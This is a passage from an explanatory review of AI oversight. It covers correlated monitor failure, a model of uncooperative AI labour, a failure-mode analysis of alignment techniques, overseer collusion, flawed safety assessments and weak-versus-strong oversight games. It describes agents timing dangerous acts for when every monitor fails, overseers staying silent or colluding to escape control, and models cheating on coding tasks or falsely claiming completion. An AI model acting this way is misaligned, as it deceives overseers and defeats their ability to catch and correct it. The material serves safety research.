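
The calculation assumes that dangerous acts come at random moments, but a misaligned agent that could recognise when all its overseers were going to fail would wait for such a moment. In the example with β = 0.1, the common cause is present on 1% of occasions, so an agent with 2,000 opportunities would find about 20. If it acted only on those, the overseers would miss every act and the risk would be about 18% instead of 0.21%. Under human-only oversight, the same tactic would only double the risk, from 0.5% to 1%, because the people already miss half of the dangerous acts. A real agent might not recognise these occasions reliably. An agent built on the same model as its overseers might do so by asking itself whether it would flag the act, but it would not know what other safeguards the company had put in place.

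Overseers can fail together even if they share no components. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Suppose 90% of dangerous acts are easy to spot and each overseer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each overseer misses 55% of them. Each overseer still misses 10% of dangerous acts overall. If three overseers fail independently within each group, all three will miss the same 1.7% of dangerous acts, rather than the 0.1% expected if they failed independently across all acts.

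The second model, however, has no floor on the miss rate, because each overseer has some chance of spotting even a hard act. Ten overseers would miss only about 0.03% of acts. Adding overseers therefore helps, although slowly, if they fail together because the acts are hard to spot, but not if they share a blind spot. A single test with two or three overseers might not distinguish these cases, because both models can give the same joint miss rate for a small group.

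Another assumption is that one flag is enough to stop an act. If the company stopped an act only when at least two of its three overseers flagged it, it would miss 2.8% of dangerous acts even if the overseers were fully independent. The risk in the example would then be 0.56%, slightly higher than with human-only oversight. But requiring agreement would reduce false alarms. If each overseer wrongly flags 1% of harmless acts, acting on any single flag could stop almost 3% of harmless acts, and someone would have to deal with each one.

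The step that turns flags into a decision can fail as well. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, add this possibility to the beta-factor model. If v is the chance that the combining step fails, then

system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × joint failure rate of the agents

so v is a second floor, which no improvement to the agents can remove. In oversight, v might be the chance that an alert goes to an inbox that nobody reads. In the example at β = 0.1, losing 1.5% of alerts would be enough to make the AI arrangement riskier than the human one.

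Tunctürk and colleagues tested their method on a system that reads official web pages about chemicals and extracts the hazard statements. They gave nine substances to each of three models ten times and combined the answers by majority vote. On substances with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70.

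They then estimated failure rates for a mix of substances, allowing for different starting assumptions:

| Arrangement | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, predicted from the three models' separate results | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, from its observed results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

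Voting protected the system against its worst model but did not clearly beat its best. If the voting step itself had failed 5% of the time, most of the advantage over Gemini would have disappeared. Raising the common-cause share from zero to its maximum increased the upper end of the prediction from about 6% to about 7%. This effect is smaller than in the oversight example, mainly because Tunctürk and colleagues define the share as a fraction of the best model's failures, and their best model hardly ever failed. The sample is also very small. When they counted each substance once instead of including repeated runs, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped, so they could not tell which performed better.

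The example favours human-only oversight most by assuming that the company learns nothing from the acts it catches. It counts 20 acts whatever happens to the first. If the company instead withdrew its agents as soon as it caught one dangerous act, then at β = 0.5 the agents would get an average of about 0.05 acts past the overseers first, and the risk would fall from 1% to about 0.05%. Even AI overseers that always failed together would then be safer than human overseers. Real companies fall somewhere in between. Anthropic, for example, keeps its agents running even though its monitor blocks thousands of their actions, many of which will be false alarms or minor matters. But a company that investigated serious cases and fixed their causes would face fewer dangerous acts over time.

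Finally, a missed act may be more dangerous under AI oversight, because companies that trust their overseers may give agents more powers as well as more work. If each act that the AI overseers miss were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, AI oversight would start to raise the risk at a β of about 0.12 instead of 0.25.

### A model of overseers that may stop cooperating

In all of these calculations, the overseers' quality stays fixed. But AI systems increasingly help build the next generation of AI, including its monitors, so a failure of oversight in one generation could weaken oversight in the next. In 2026 David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of this process. He knew of no earlier attempt to quantify how well oversight keeps pace with the systems being overseen.

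The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps make later systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee. Each also tends to produce more of itself, for example by shaping the training of the next generation. One AI system can contribute to both pools, because the model classifies behaviour task by task. Behaviour is "uncooperative" if a sufficiently good audit, done later with better tools, would flag it. This is close to misalignment, but it refers to what systems do rather than what they want.

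Uncooperative labour comes from two sources. Cooperative systems and people produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative labour produces more of itself. Developers reduce uncooperative labour by finding and fixing problems, but they can only fix the problems they have found.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour; the cooperative share is c = 1 − u | starts at 5% |
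| h | Human labour divided by AI labour | starts at 5 |
| k | Leakage rate | 0.062 |
| r | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
| γ | Speed at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |
| δ | Share of intercepted labour that developers discard, with the rest becoming cooperative | 0.7 |
| ρ | Speed at which developers fix known problems | 1.27 |
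| m | Productivity of monitoring work | about 1 |
| g | New blind spots that arrive with growth itself | about 1 |
| a | Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 |

The full model lets people and AI differ in their leakage and in their skill at monitoring. The central case treats them as equal, which gives these equations:

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| New uncooperative labour before any correction | G = k(c + h) + ru |
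| All new labour | F = c + h + ru − δXG |
| Change in the uncooperative share | u′ = γ[(1 − X)G/F − u] |
| Change in relative human labour | h′ = −h |
| Change in known but unfixed problems | b′ = m(c + h)/F − ρb − b |
| Change in fixed problems | s′ = ρb − s |
| Change in what monitoring does not cover | e′ = g + amu/F − e |
| Fraction observed | O = (b + s)/(b + s + e) |
| Fraction fixed | X = s/(b + s + e) |

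A dash after a symbol means its rate of change per unit of growth in total AI labour, rather than per year. One unit of growth multiplies AI labour by about 2.7. Fast and slow expansions of AI therefore follow the same path and differ only in how many years they take.

The equation for b contains the cooperative share, c, because cooperative AI does monitoring work. The equation for e contains the uncooperative share, u, because uncooperative AI works on evading the monitors. When u rises, more AI works on evasion and less on monitoring, so less of the misbehaviour gets fixed and u can rise further. AI can therefore help oversight keep pace with AI only while most of the helpers stay cooperative.

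At the start of the central case, people supply five times as much labour as AI does, so the 5% of AI labour that is uncooperative is less than 1% of all labour. As AI grows, human labour matters less and the uncooperative pool's ability to reproduce itself matters more. Once human labour is negligible, a 5% pool would receive about 8% of new labour, so its share grows until it reaches about 25%. At that share, leakage supplies 0.05 units of uncooperative labour and self-reproduction supplies 0.25. Developers fix about 19% of these 0.30 units, which leaves 0.24 out of a total of 0.96, so the share stays at about 25%.

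In the model's long run, the uncooperative share either settles below 100% or reaches it, and no single moment decides which. EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. In the central case, the share crosses 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal if growth continues at its assumed rate.

If AI did no monitoring, the outcome would be much worse. Human monitoring would shrink relative to the systems it had to cover, so the observed fraction would fall towards zero and the uncooperative share would rise to 100%. This supports the view that AI oversight is necessary, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions that the human workforce stays the same size and that every unit of AI growth brings new blind spots. The model is little help in judging whether to deploy less AI instead,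 because it measures everything against growth in AI labour. It also has only one observed fraction and no term for overseers that fail together, so it can't show whether two different monitors would be better than two similar ones.

### How far to trust the 25% figure

Small changes to some inputs lead to very different outcomes. If uncooperative labour reproduced itself about 4% better than cooperative labour, its share would rise to complete takeover instead of settling near 25%. Halving the leakage rate, tripling monitoring effort, or fixing known problems six times as fast would each lower the share from about 25% to below 10%. Faster fixing alone could not bring it below about 8%, because developers would still miss whatever their monitors had not found.

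EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven of the inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Allowing leakage and self-reproduction to vary over time lowered that 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a temporary surge in uncooperative labour can do lasting damage while a lull gains little. These percentages are not probabilities of catastrophe, because they depend on the ranges Johnston chose and an uncooperative share of 10% might or might not lead to disaster.

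The evidence behind the inputs is uneven. For the starting share, EleutherAI took 2.5% as the rate of observed misbehaviour, based on OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning and Google DeepMind's tests for sabotage. It then doubled the figure to 5% by assuming that monitors see half of all misbehaviour. That assumption comes from experiments in which monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of hidden tasks, and from cybersecurity, where organisations detect about 43% of intrusions themselves. The estimate of how quickly misbehaviour is fixed comes from Anthropic's published audits, in which known kinds halved about every four months. Johnston then chose a leakage rate that would keep today's share roughly steady. He had no real data for self-reproduction and used 1 as a starting point, although the outcome is extremely sensitive to this value.

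One implication of the model is that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in an old AI model than earlier audits did, and Anthropic's reports do show this pattern. This is a weak test, because almost any theory in which audits improve would predict the same. A stronger test would be EleutherAI's prediction that, without extra effort on safety, observed misbehaviour will start to curve upwards as AI does more of the work of building AI.

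Observed misbehaviour was a fairly informative warning sign in the simulations. Of the runs in which it was no higher than today when AI labour reached five times human labour, 79% ended below the 10% line, compared with 22% of the other runs. But every safe run had an unsafe counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe run's indefinitely. Low observed misbehaviour therefore can't establish that a system is safe, although high observed misbehaviour can still be a reason for concern.

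Sudden failures should be easier to see than gradual ones. EleutherAI compares its results with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which a company's AI systems turn against it. Johnston represents this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, where 90% of the effort to reproduce cooperative AI produces uncooperative AI instead. New uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of evading their monitors, so observed misbehaviour rises to a noticeable peak before oversight collapses. A slow increase in leakage might never produce such a peak. Even a visible problem would be hard to solve. With leakage at 0.9, 30 times as much success at both monitoring and fixing would still leave the uncooperative share slightly above 10%.

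Johnston lists many other simplifications. Leakage stays constant in the model, although more ambitious systems may leak more. Corrections never fall on cooperative labour by mistake, so the model leaves out the harm from false alarms. Companies do not respond to bad news by spending more on safety, and large uncooperative pools do not attack cooperative ones. The model also leaves out methods that limit damage without first detecting misbehaviour, such as restrictions on what a company's AI agents can access.

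The model treats all misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself, which is probably its most important simplification. EleutherAI accepts that this is not true today and uses it as a rough proxy for what may happen later. An AI that cheats on a coding task does not usually cause its successors to cheat. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

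## Conceptual analyses of what would defeat several safeguards at once

In the probability models, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether safeguards fail together, but nobody can measure how likely that is for AI systems that do not exist yet. Some researchers have tried to reason about it instead, by listing the conditions under which each safeguard would fail and looking for conditions that appear on several lists. This can't produce a value for the common-cause share, but it can identify weaknesses that tests on today's systems might miss.

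### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, offer what they believe is the first dedicated analysis of this kind. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of stacking protections so that a system stays safe even if some fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it. Dung and Mai point out that it works only if the protections fail under different conditions. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a "backdoor", a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

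Their analysis covers only methods that make a system safe through its training or design. They leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which they call promising additional layers because they work so differently. At the coding company, the analysis would apply to the second model when it scores the agent in training, but not when it reads the agent's finished changes.

Three of the seven techniques are AI feedback, debate and weak-to-strong training. The other four are:

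- Human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them.
- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions, with stated uncertainty, but pursues no goals.
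- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Developers train the next system to match the combined result, then repeat the process.

For Dung and Mai, a failure mode is a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They consider seven:

- Developers can't or won't pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safe method.
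- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems begin to fake agreement with their developers' aims early in training, which researchers call deceptive alignment.
- AI systems collude.
- Training produces emergent misalignment, where a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
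- Systems learn to behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations.

The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme ability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
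| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### How they reached these verdicts

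The most useful comparison for judging AI oversight is between human feedback and AI feedback. Both are cheap, and companies want them regardless of safety because they make products more helpful. Both could fail against a system that pretends to be aligned during training. They differ in the table only on collusion, which Dung and Mai rule out for human feedback because no AI system does the rating and no small group of people controls the result. On this analysis, replacing human raters with AI adds the possibility of collusion without removing any other failure mode.

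That is a little unfair to AI feedback, because the two methods fail at extreme ability for different reasons. People can't judge work far beyond their own skills, however gradually AI reaches that level, but AI evaluators can improve along with the systems they train and might fail only if one generation were much more able than the last. Dung and Mai still answer "yes" for both, since they know of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the evaluator is substantially weaker than the system in training. They give weak-to-strong training the same verdicts for similar reasons, since each generation helps train the next and a large jump in ability could leave the teacher too weak to train its successor.

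Dung and Mai are unsure how many resources debate would require, since it takes several rounds between AI systems and a human judge, though a trained model might replace the judge. They expect debate to fail once AI systems are capable enough, and compare a person judging superintelligent debaters to a gorilla judging a debate between people. They rule out deception as a way debate could fail because mathematical results show that honest strategies succeed in debate under idealised assumptions. This is one of their weaker verdicts, because two debaters that both hide their aims have the most reason to collude, and Dung and Mai do consider collusion a way debate could fail.

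Representation engineering avoids most of the failure modes because it acts on a model's internal activity and doesn't need anyone to judge the model's answers. It could still fail against a system that became deceptive before developers applied it, and it might teach a system to deceive better. Scientist AI avoids deceptive alignment if only a system with goals can be deceptive in this way, which Dung and Mai think can be argued. Its main weakness is that it would probably be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to break down every task.

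Some verdicts in the table conflict with the reasons in the text. Dung and Mai write that extreme ability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. They also write that the systems in iterated amplification may deceive or collude while working on separate parts of a task, but the table has "no" for both.

### What follows from the overlaps

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training is very risky, because these techniques share almost all their failure modes. They would prioritise research on techniques that fail under unusual conditions, even over techniques that fail less often. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since private companies fear falling behind if they accept its safety tax. They recommend that companies research combining debate with representation engineering, because the two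 share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation.

Most of the benefit of combining debate with representation engineering comes from representation engineering. Debate adds only protection against deception, and the judgement that it does so rests on idealised assumptions. According to the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI would be an even better pair, since no failure mode defeats both. But the safety tax differs from the other failure modes. If developers reject Scientist AI because of its safety tax, it can't protect them from anything.

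The table also gives limited information about how likely safeguards are to fail together. Two techniques that share a failure mode might fail together nearly always or hardly ever. Separate failure modes might also occur at the same time. For example, a sudden jump in ability could make systems better at deceiving people and also make their debates too hard to follow, which would defeat both representation engineering and debate. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as an estimate of how often safeguards will fail together.

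### Why an overseer might side with the system it watches

Collusion is the only failure mode in the table that arises from using AI to supervise AI, and it could affect monitors and auditors as well as trainers. As Karnofsky noted of auditors, a misaligned overseer might serve its own aims best by staying silent. If the company would respond to a report by retraining every system built on the same model, the overseer would lose its chance of getting what it wants by reporting the agent. It may also benefit from the agent's success if it keeps quiet.

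Whether an overseer gains by staying silent about a scheme depends on what the other overseers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful scheme is worth twice as much to each overseer as the reward for reporting it, and that a single report ends the scheme. An overseer then does better by staying silent only if the chance that all the others stay silent is above one half. If each overseer thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of staying silent, two overseers would both stay silent. With eight, the chance that the other seven all stay silent is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so each would do better to report. Each also knows that the others are making the same calculation, which makes silence even less attractive.

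This reasoning fails if the eight overseers are copies of one model. Even without communicating or agreeing in advance, each copy can expect the others to decide as it does, so adding copies does not make a report more likely.

Copies might still be rivals, depending on their aims. If each wants to be the one the company keeps running, they are competing, and each has a reason to report the others. If they all want the same change in the world, they don't care which copy brings it about. Developers can't yet choose with any confidence which kind of aim the copies have.

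A small overseer is probably less likely to collude than a large one, because it is worse at predicting other systems and at working out what it would gain by staying silent. But it is also worse at spotting misconduct, so a company that chose small overseers to prevent collusion might miss more misconduct overall.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that developers can readily prevent collusion among AI systems, even systems far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that reprints the argument, he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish it.

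Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. He adds that developers have ordinary practical reasons to choose the conditions that make it harder.

| Feature | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Practical reason for the harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Systems that refuse to take part | The scheme survives them | One is enough to ruin it | More critics find more errors |
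| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks |
| Communication | Any two systems can communicate | Information flows through few channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies between parts |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visible | Fixed models give stable results |
| Knowledge of the situation | All know the conditions above | Each lacks some of the facts | Each system needs only what its task requires |

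He expects organisations to use AI roughly as follows: some systems would compete to propose plans, and others to find problems in them. People would choose a plan with the critics' advice. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps while separate systems reported to people on budgets, progress and compliance with the law. No single system would control the whole task, and, as in Karnofsky's checks and balances, no single one would need to be trustworthy.

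In comments he added in 2025, Drexler called it a mistake to assume that using advanced AI must carry catastrophic risk until there is a breakthrough in alignment, and said that arguments for restricting AI should not rest on that assumption. He still thought alignment research extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful.

### Objections to Drexler's argument

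The standard objection is that even if designers reward each system for exposing the others, the systems may find a way to cooperate that the designers never considered. This could happen if all the systems would do better by cooperating and are much more intelligent than their designers. They may also predict one another better than people can predict them. They could then have good reason to trust one another, even though people would have no way to judge whether to trust any of them.

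Giving AI systems different aims may not be enough to stop them from colluding, because different aims need not be opposed. Suppose two systems each value getting their own way at 1 and being shut down at 0. If they escape human control together and then have an equal chance of winning, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being shut down. They would refuse only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Nobody knows how to train aims so exactly opposed.

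However, people can also make offers. If each system could reliably earn something worth 0.6 by reporting the other, each would do better to report. The two systems also have to trust each other not to break their bargain later, when one may be much stronger. This reply depends on people having enough power to keep their promises, so it is more convincing for systems near human ability than for ones far beyond it.

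Part of the disagreement is about what Drexler needs to show. He claims that collusion is avoidable, so he needs only one practical arrangement that prevents it, and examples of arrangements that would fail do not refute him. But a company benefits only if its own arrangement meets his conditions, and common designs meet them only in part. Debate, for example, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, has just two participants, who can be copies of one model. Each sees everything the other says, and they reply over several turns. Debate clearly meets only one of Drexler's conditions, that participants have opposed aims, since only one debater can win.

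Company monitoring meets only some of the same conditions. A monitor that reads one transcript and then starts afresh makes single decisions and has little opportunity to reach a tacit agreement with the agent. But when Anthropic checked Claude models doing AI research for cheating, the model that read their transcripts was also a version of Claude, so the monitor and the agents were far from diverse.

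One overseer's refusal to join a scheme can ruin it only if people believe the overseer's report. Critics rewarded for finding faults may invent some, and a company that received a hundred false reports for every true one might ignore its only honest overseer.

### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even overseers that hide nothing could mislead the people who rely on them. All four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was among those who first proposed debate.

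One plan is to have AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make the next generation safe. The agents and human researchers study the next agent and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the next agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming and that each increase in ability is small enough for the current agent to handle.

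This plan could fail through sabotage, or because the researchers find no way to make the next agent safe and know it. Bowkis and colleagues leave both possibilities aside and concentrate on assessments that look convincing but are wrong. Researchers can't safely put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real agent. The paper calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which means that there are no clear criteria for a good answer and human judgement is systematically flawed. (Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy too, but people do it well.)

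Human scientists also make lasting errors on such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Later experiments and theories corrected the error, as usually happens in science. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because the first sign of an error could be a misaligned agent already in use.

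Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than human ones:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the kind people overlook.
- Agents make mistakes that a human researcher would not. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
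- Agents with the same training are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to spot.
- Some arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models tend to mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that current models sometimes misrepresent their work, but not that reviewers fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that this will change, which is plausible but untested.

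### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, the combined evidence is much weaker than it seems.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Before testing, a company thinks its new agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It runs five tests, and the agent passes them all. A safe agent passes every test, and an unsafe agent passes each one a quarter of the time, so each pass favours "safe" by 4 to 1.

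If the tests are independent, the company can multiply the odds:

odds of safe = 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

This is a probability of 99.9%. Now suppose the tests share one flaw, so that any unsafe agent that passes one passes them all. The last four tests then add no evidence beyond the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the probability is only 80%.

In practice the company would not know which case it was in. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests share the flaw, the chance that an unsafe agent passes all five is

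0.9 × (1/4)^5 + 0.1 × 1/4 ≈ 0.026

| Chance that all five tests share the flaw | Odds of safe | Probability of safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 10% | about 39 to 1 | 97.5% |
| 50% | about 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A 10% chance that the tests aren't independent raises the probability that the agent is unsafe from about 0.1% to 2.5%. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because the odds that the agent is safe can't rise above 40 to 1. The beta-factor model similarly limits how far adding overseers can reduce the risk that they all fail. The error would also build up over successive generations. If ten agents in turn each passed such an assessment, a company that assumed independence would put the chance that at least one was unsafe at about 1%, when it should be about 23%.

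Correcting for shared flaws requires knowing what they are. Bowkis and colleagues trace them to agents that share training and data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares methods and assumptions. Some are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique. Others can't be found by comparing papers in pairs, because a group of papers may be connected even if no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next agent gains an ability that many papers assumed it lacked, they all become unreliable together.

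### Why debate and task decomposition do not solve this

Scalable oversight methods usually split a hard question into easier ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using these methods for safety assessments. One is that some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Experts may disagree, but the methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer. Splitting the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

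The more serious problem comes when someone has to combine the answers. A debate can be decided by one disputed step because it treats a claim as a chain of deductions, in which sound steps guarantee a sound conclusion. A judge could check the five tests one by one and correctly confirm that each favours "safe" by 4 to 1, but this would never reveal the mistake of multiplying the results as if they were independent.

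A debater could object that the tests share an assumption, which would at least alert the judge to the problem. The judge would then have to estimate the chance of a shared flaw, which is another fuzzy question. An estimate of 10% gives a result of 97.5%, while an estimate of 50% gives 89%. Debate may therefore help people notice shared flaws without helping them decide how much to lower their confidence.

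Training agents to make these judgements well is also hard. Developers could train them on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. But to check whether it had, developers would need to recognise good judgement on the hard task, which they can't reliably do.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several lines of research. Developers could test whether agents can forecast events that depend on one another, since the outcomes of those events are known. An agent could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check. Developers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. Condensing the research would reduce the number of connections to consider, though errors shared by the original studies might survive in the new ones.

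They also look to safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as nuclear power and aviation use to show that a system is safe. Some specialists map how pieces of evidence connect using Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. AI developers may not be making full use of these industries' experience. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that research on safety cases for AI alignment has borrowed the term and the basic idea from them but departs significantly from their established practice.

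Neither Bowkis and colleagues nor Dung and Mai appear to have received a published reply. The closest to an opposing view of automated safety research is an earlier essay by Carlsmith, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), which Bowkis and colleagues cite. Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He is correspondingly optimistic about this part of the work, although he agrees that some kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. The two views are compatible on individual experiments but differ on the overall assessment, where researchers have to combine many experiments and may not be able to wait for later work to correct their mistakes.

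Human researchers would face the same difficulty if they did all the work themselves, and they might share as many assumptions as the agents do. AI could help by repeating an experiment under many different assumptions more cheaply than people can. The main danger is that a large volume of AI research makes a company overconfident, and the company then deploys an agent it would otherwise have held back.

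## Experiments on AI supervising more capable AI

Dung and Mai listed extreme ability among the conditions that could defeat most oversight methods, but their analysis could not show how large a capability gap an overseer can handle. Researchers have tried to measure this by having weaker models supervise stronger ones. They mostly use tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems or games with a winner, so that they can count the overseer's mistakes.

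### Separate ratings for overseers and the systems they watch

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an overseen system that tries to defeat it. They compare players using Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen system's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

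Players with equal ratings each win half their games. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one as overseer and one as overseen system, because a model that is good at hiding something may be poor at spotting what others hide. They had the models play both roles against one another and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

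They expected skill at a game to rise with general ability along a straight line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of ability a model can't play the game at all, so a small improvement makes no difference. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Above some higher level a model already plays perfectly, as most adults do at noughts and crosses, and more ability adds nothing. Between the two plateaus,

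game rating = lower plateau + α × (general ability − ability at which skill starts to rise)

where α is the slope. If α is 2, each extra point of general ability adds two points of skill at the game.

Results from a simple counting game fit this pattern fairly well. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins, so a player who gets to 16 can always win. Engels and colleagues asked models to write programs that played the game. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability and levelled off once the programs played perfectly, although some of the weaker models did not fit the curve.

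### Four oversight games

*Mafia* is a party game with five villagers, who act as overseers, and one hidden killer. The killer removes a player each night, and each day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. As models' general ability rose, they got better at both roles, but they improved faster as villagers.

In *Debate*, a judge oversees two debaters who argue for three rounds. More capable judges did better on questions that test common misconceptions. The debaters' ratings stayed flat, which is natural when two equally capable opponents cancel each other out. On another set of questions, capability made little difference in either role.

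*Backdoor Code* is the closest to the coding company's problem. The overseen system, the attacker, adds a hidden flaw to a program. It wins if the program passes its normal tests, gives a wrong output on an input the attacker chose, and gets past an overseer that inspects the code. The attackers' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' ratings barely rose. More capable attackers won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better, so this source of improvement should run out once nearly all the flaws work.

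In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates what happens and decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games, each covering five simulated months. More capable monitors did better, while more capable escapers did about as well as weaker ones.

### Nested oversight

A company might trust a small model but need to supervise a much more capable one. It could have the small model supervise a slightly more capable one, then trust that model to supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

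The calculation is simplest if both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps, and *a* the overseer's advantage in rating over a system exactly as capable as itself. Each step covers a gap of *D*/*n*, so

chance that every step succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Overseer has no advantage at equal ability |
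|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 23.0% | 0.01% |

Splitting the capability gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. When the game strongly favours overseers, the best number of steps approaches *D* × ln(10)/400, where *D* is the gap in points, or about one step for every 174 points. When the game favours neither side, one step is best, although its chance of success is tiny. Nested oversight therefore works only for tasks where the overseer would usually beat a system as capable as itself.

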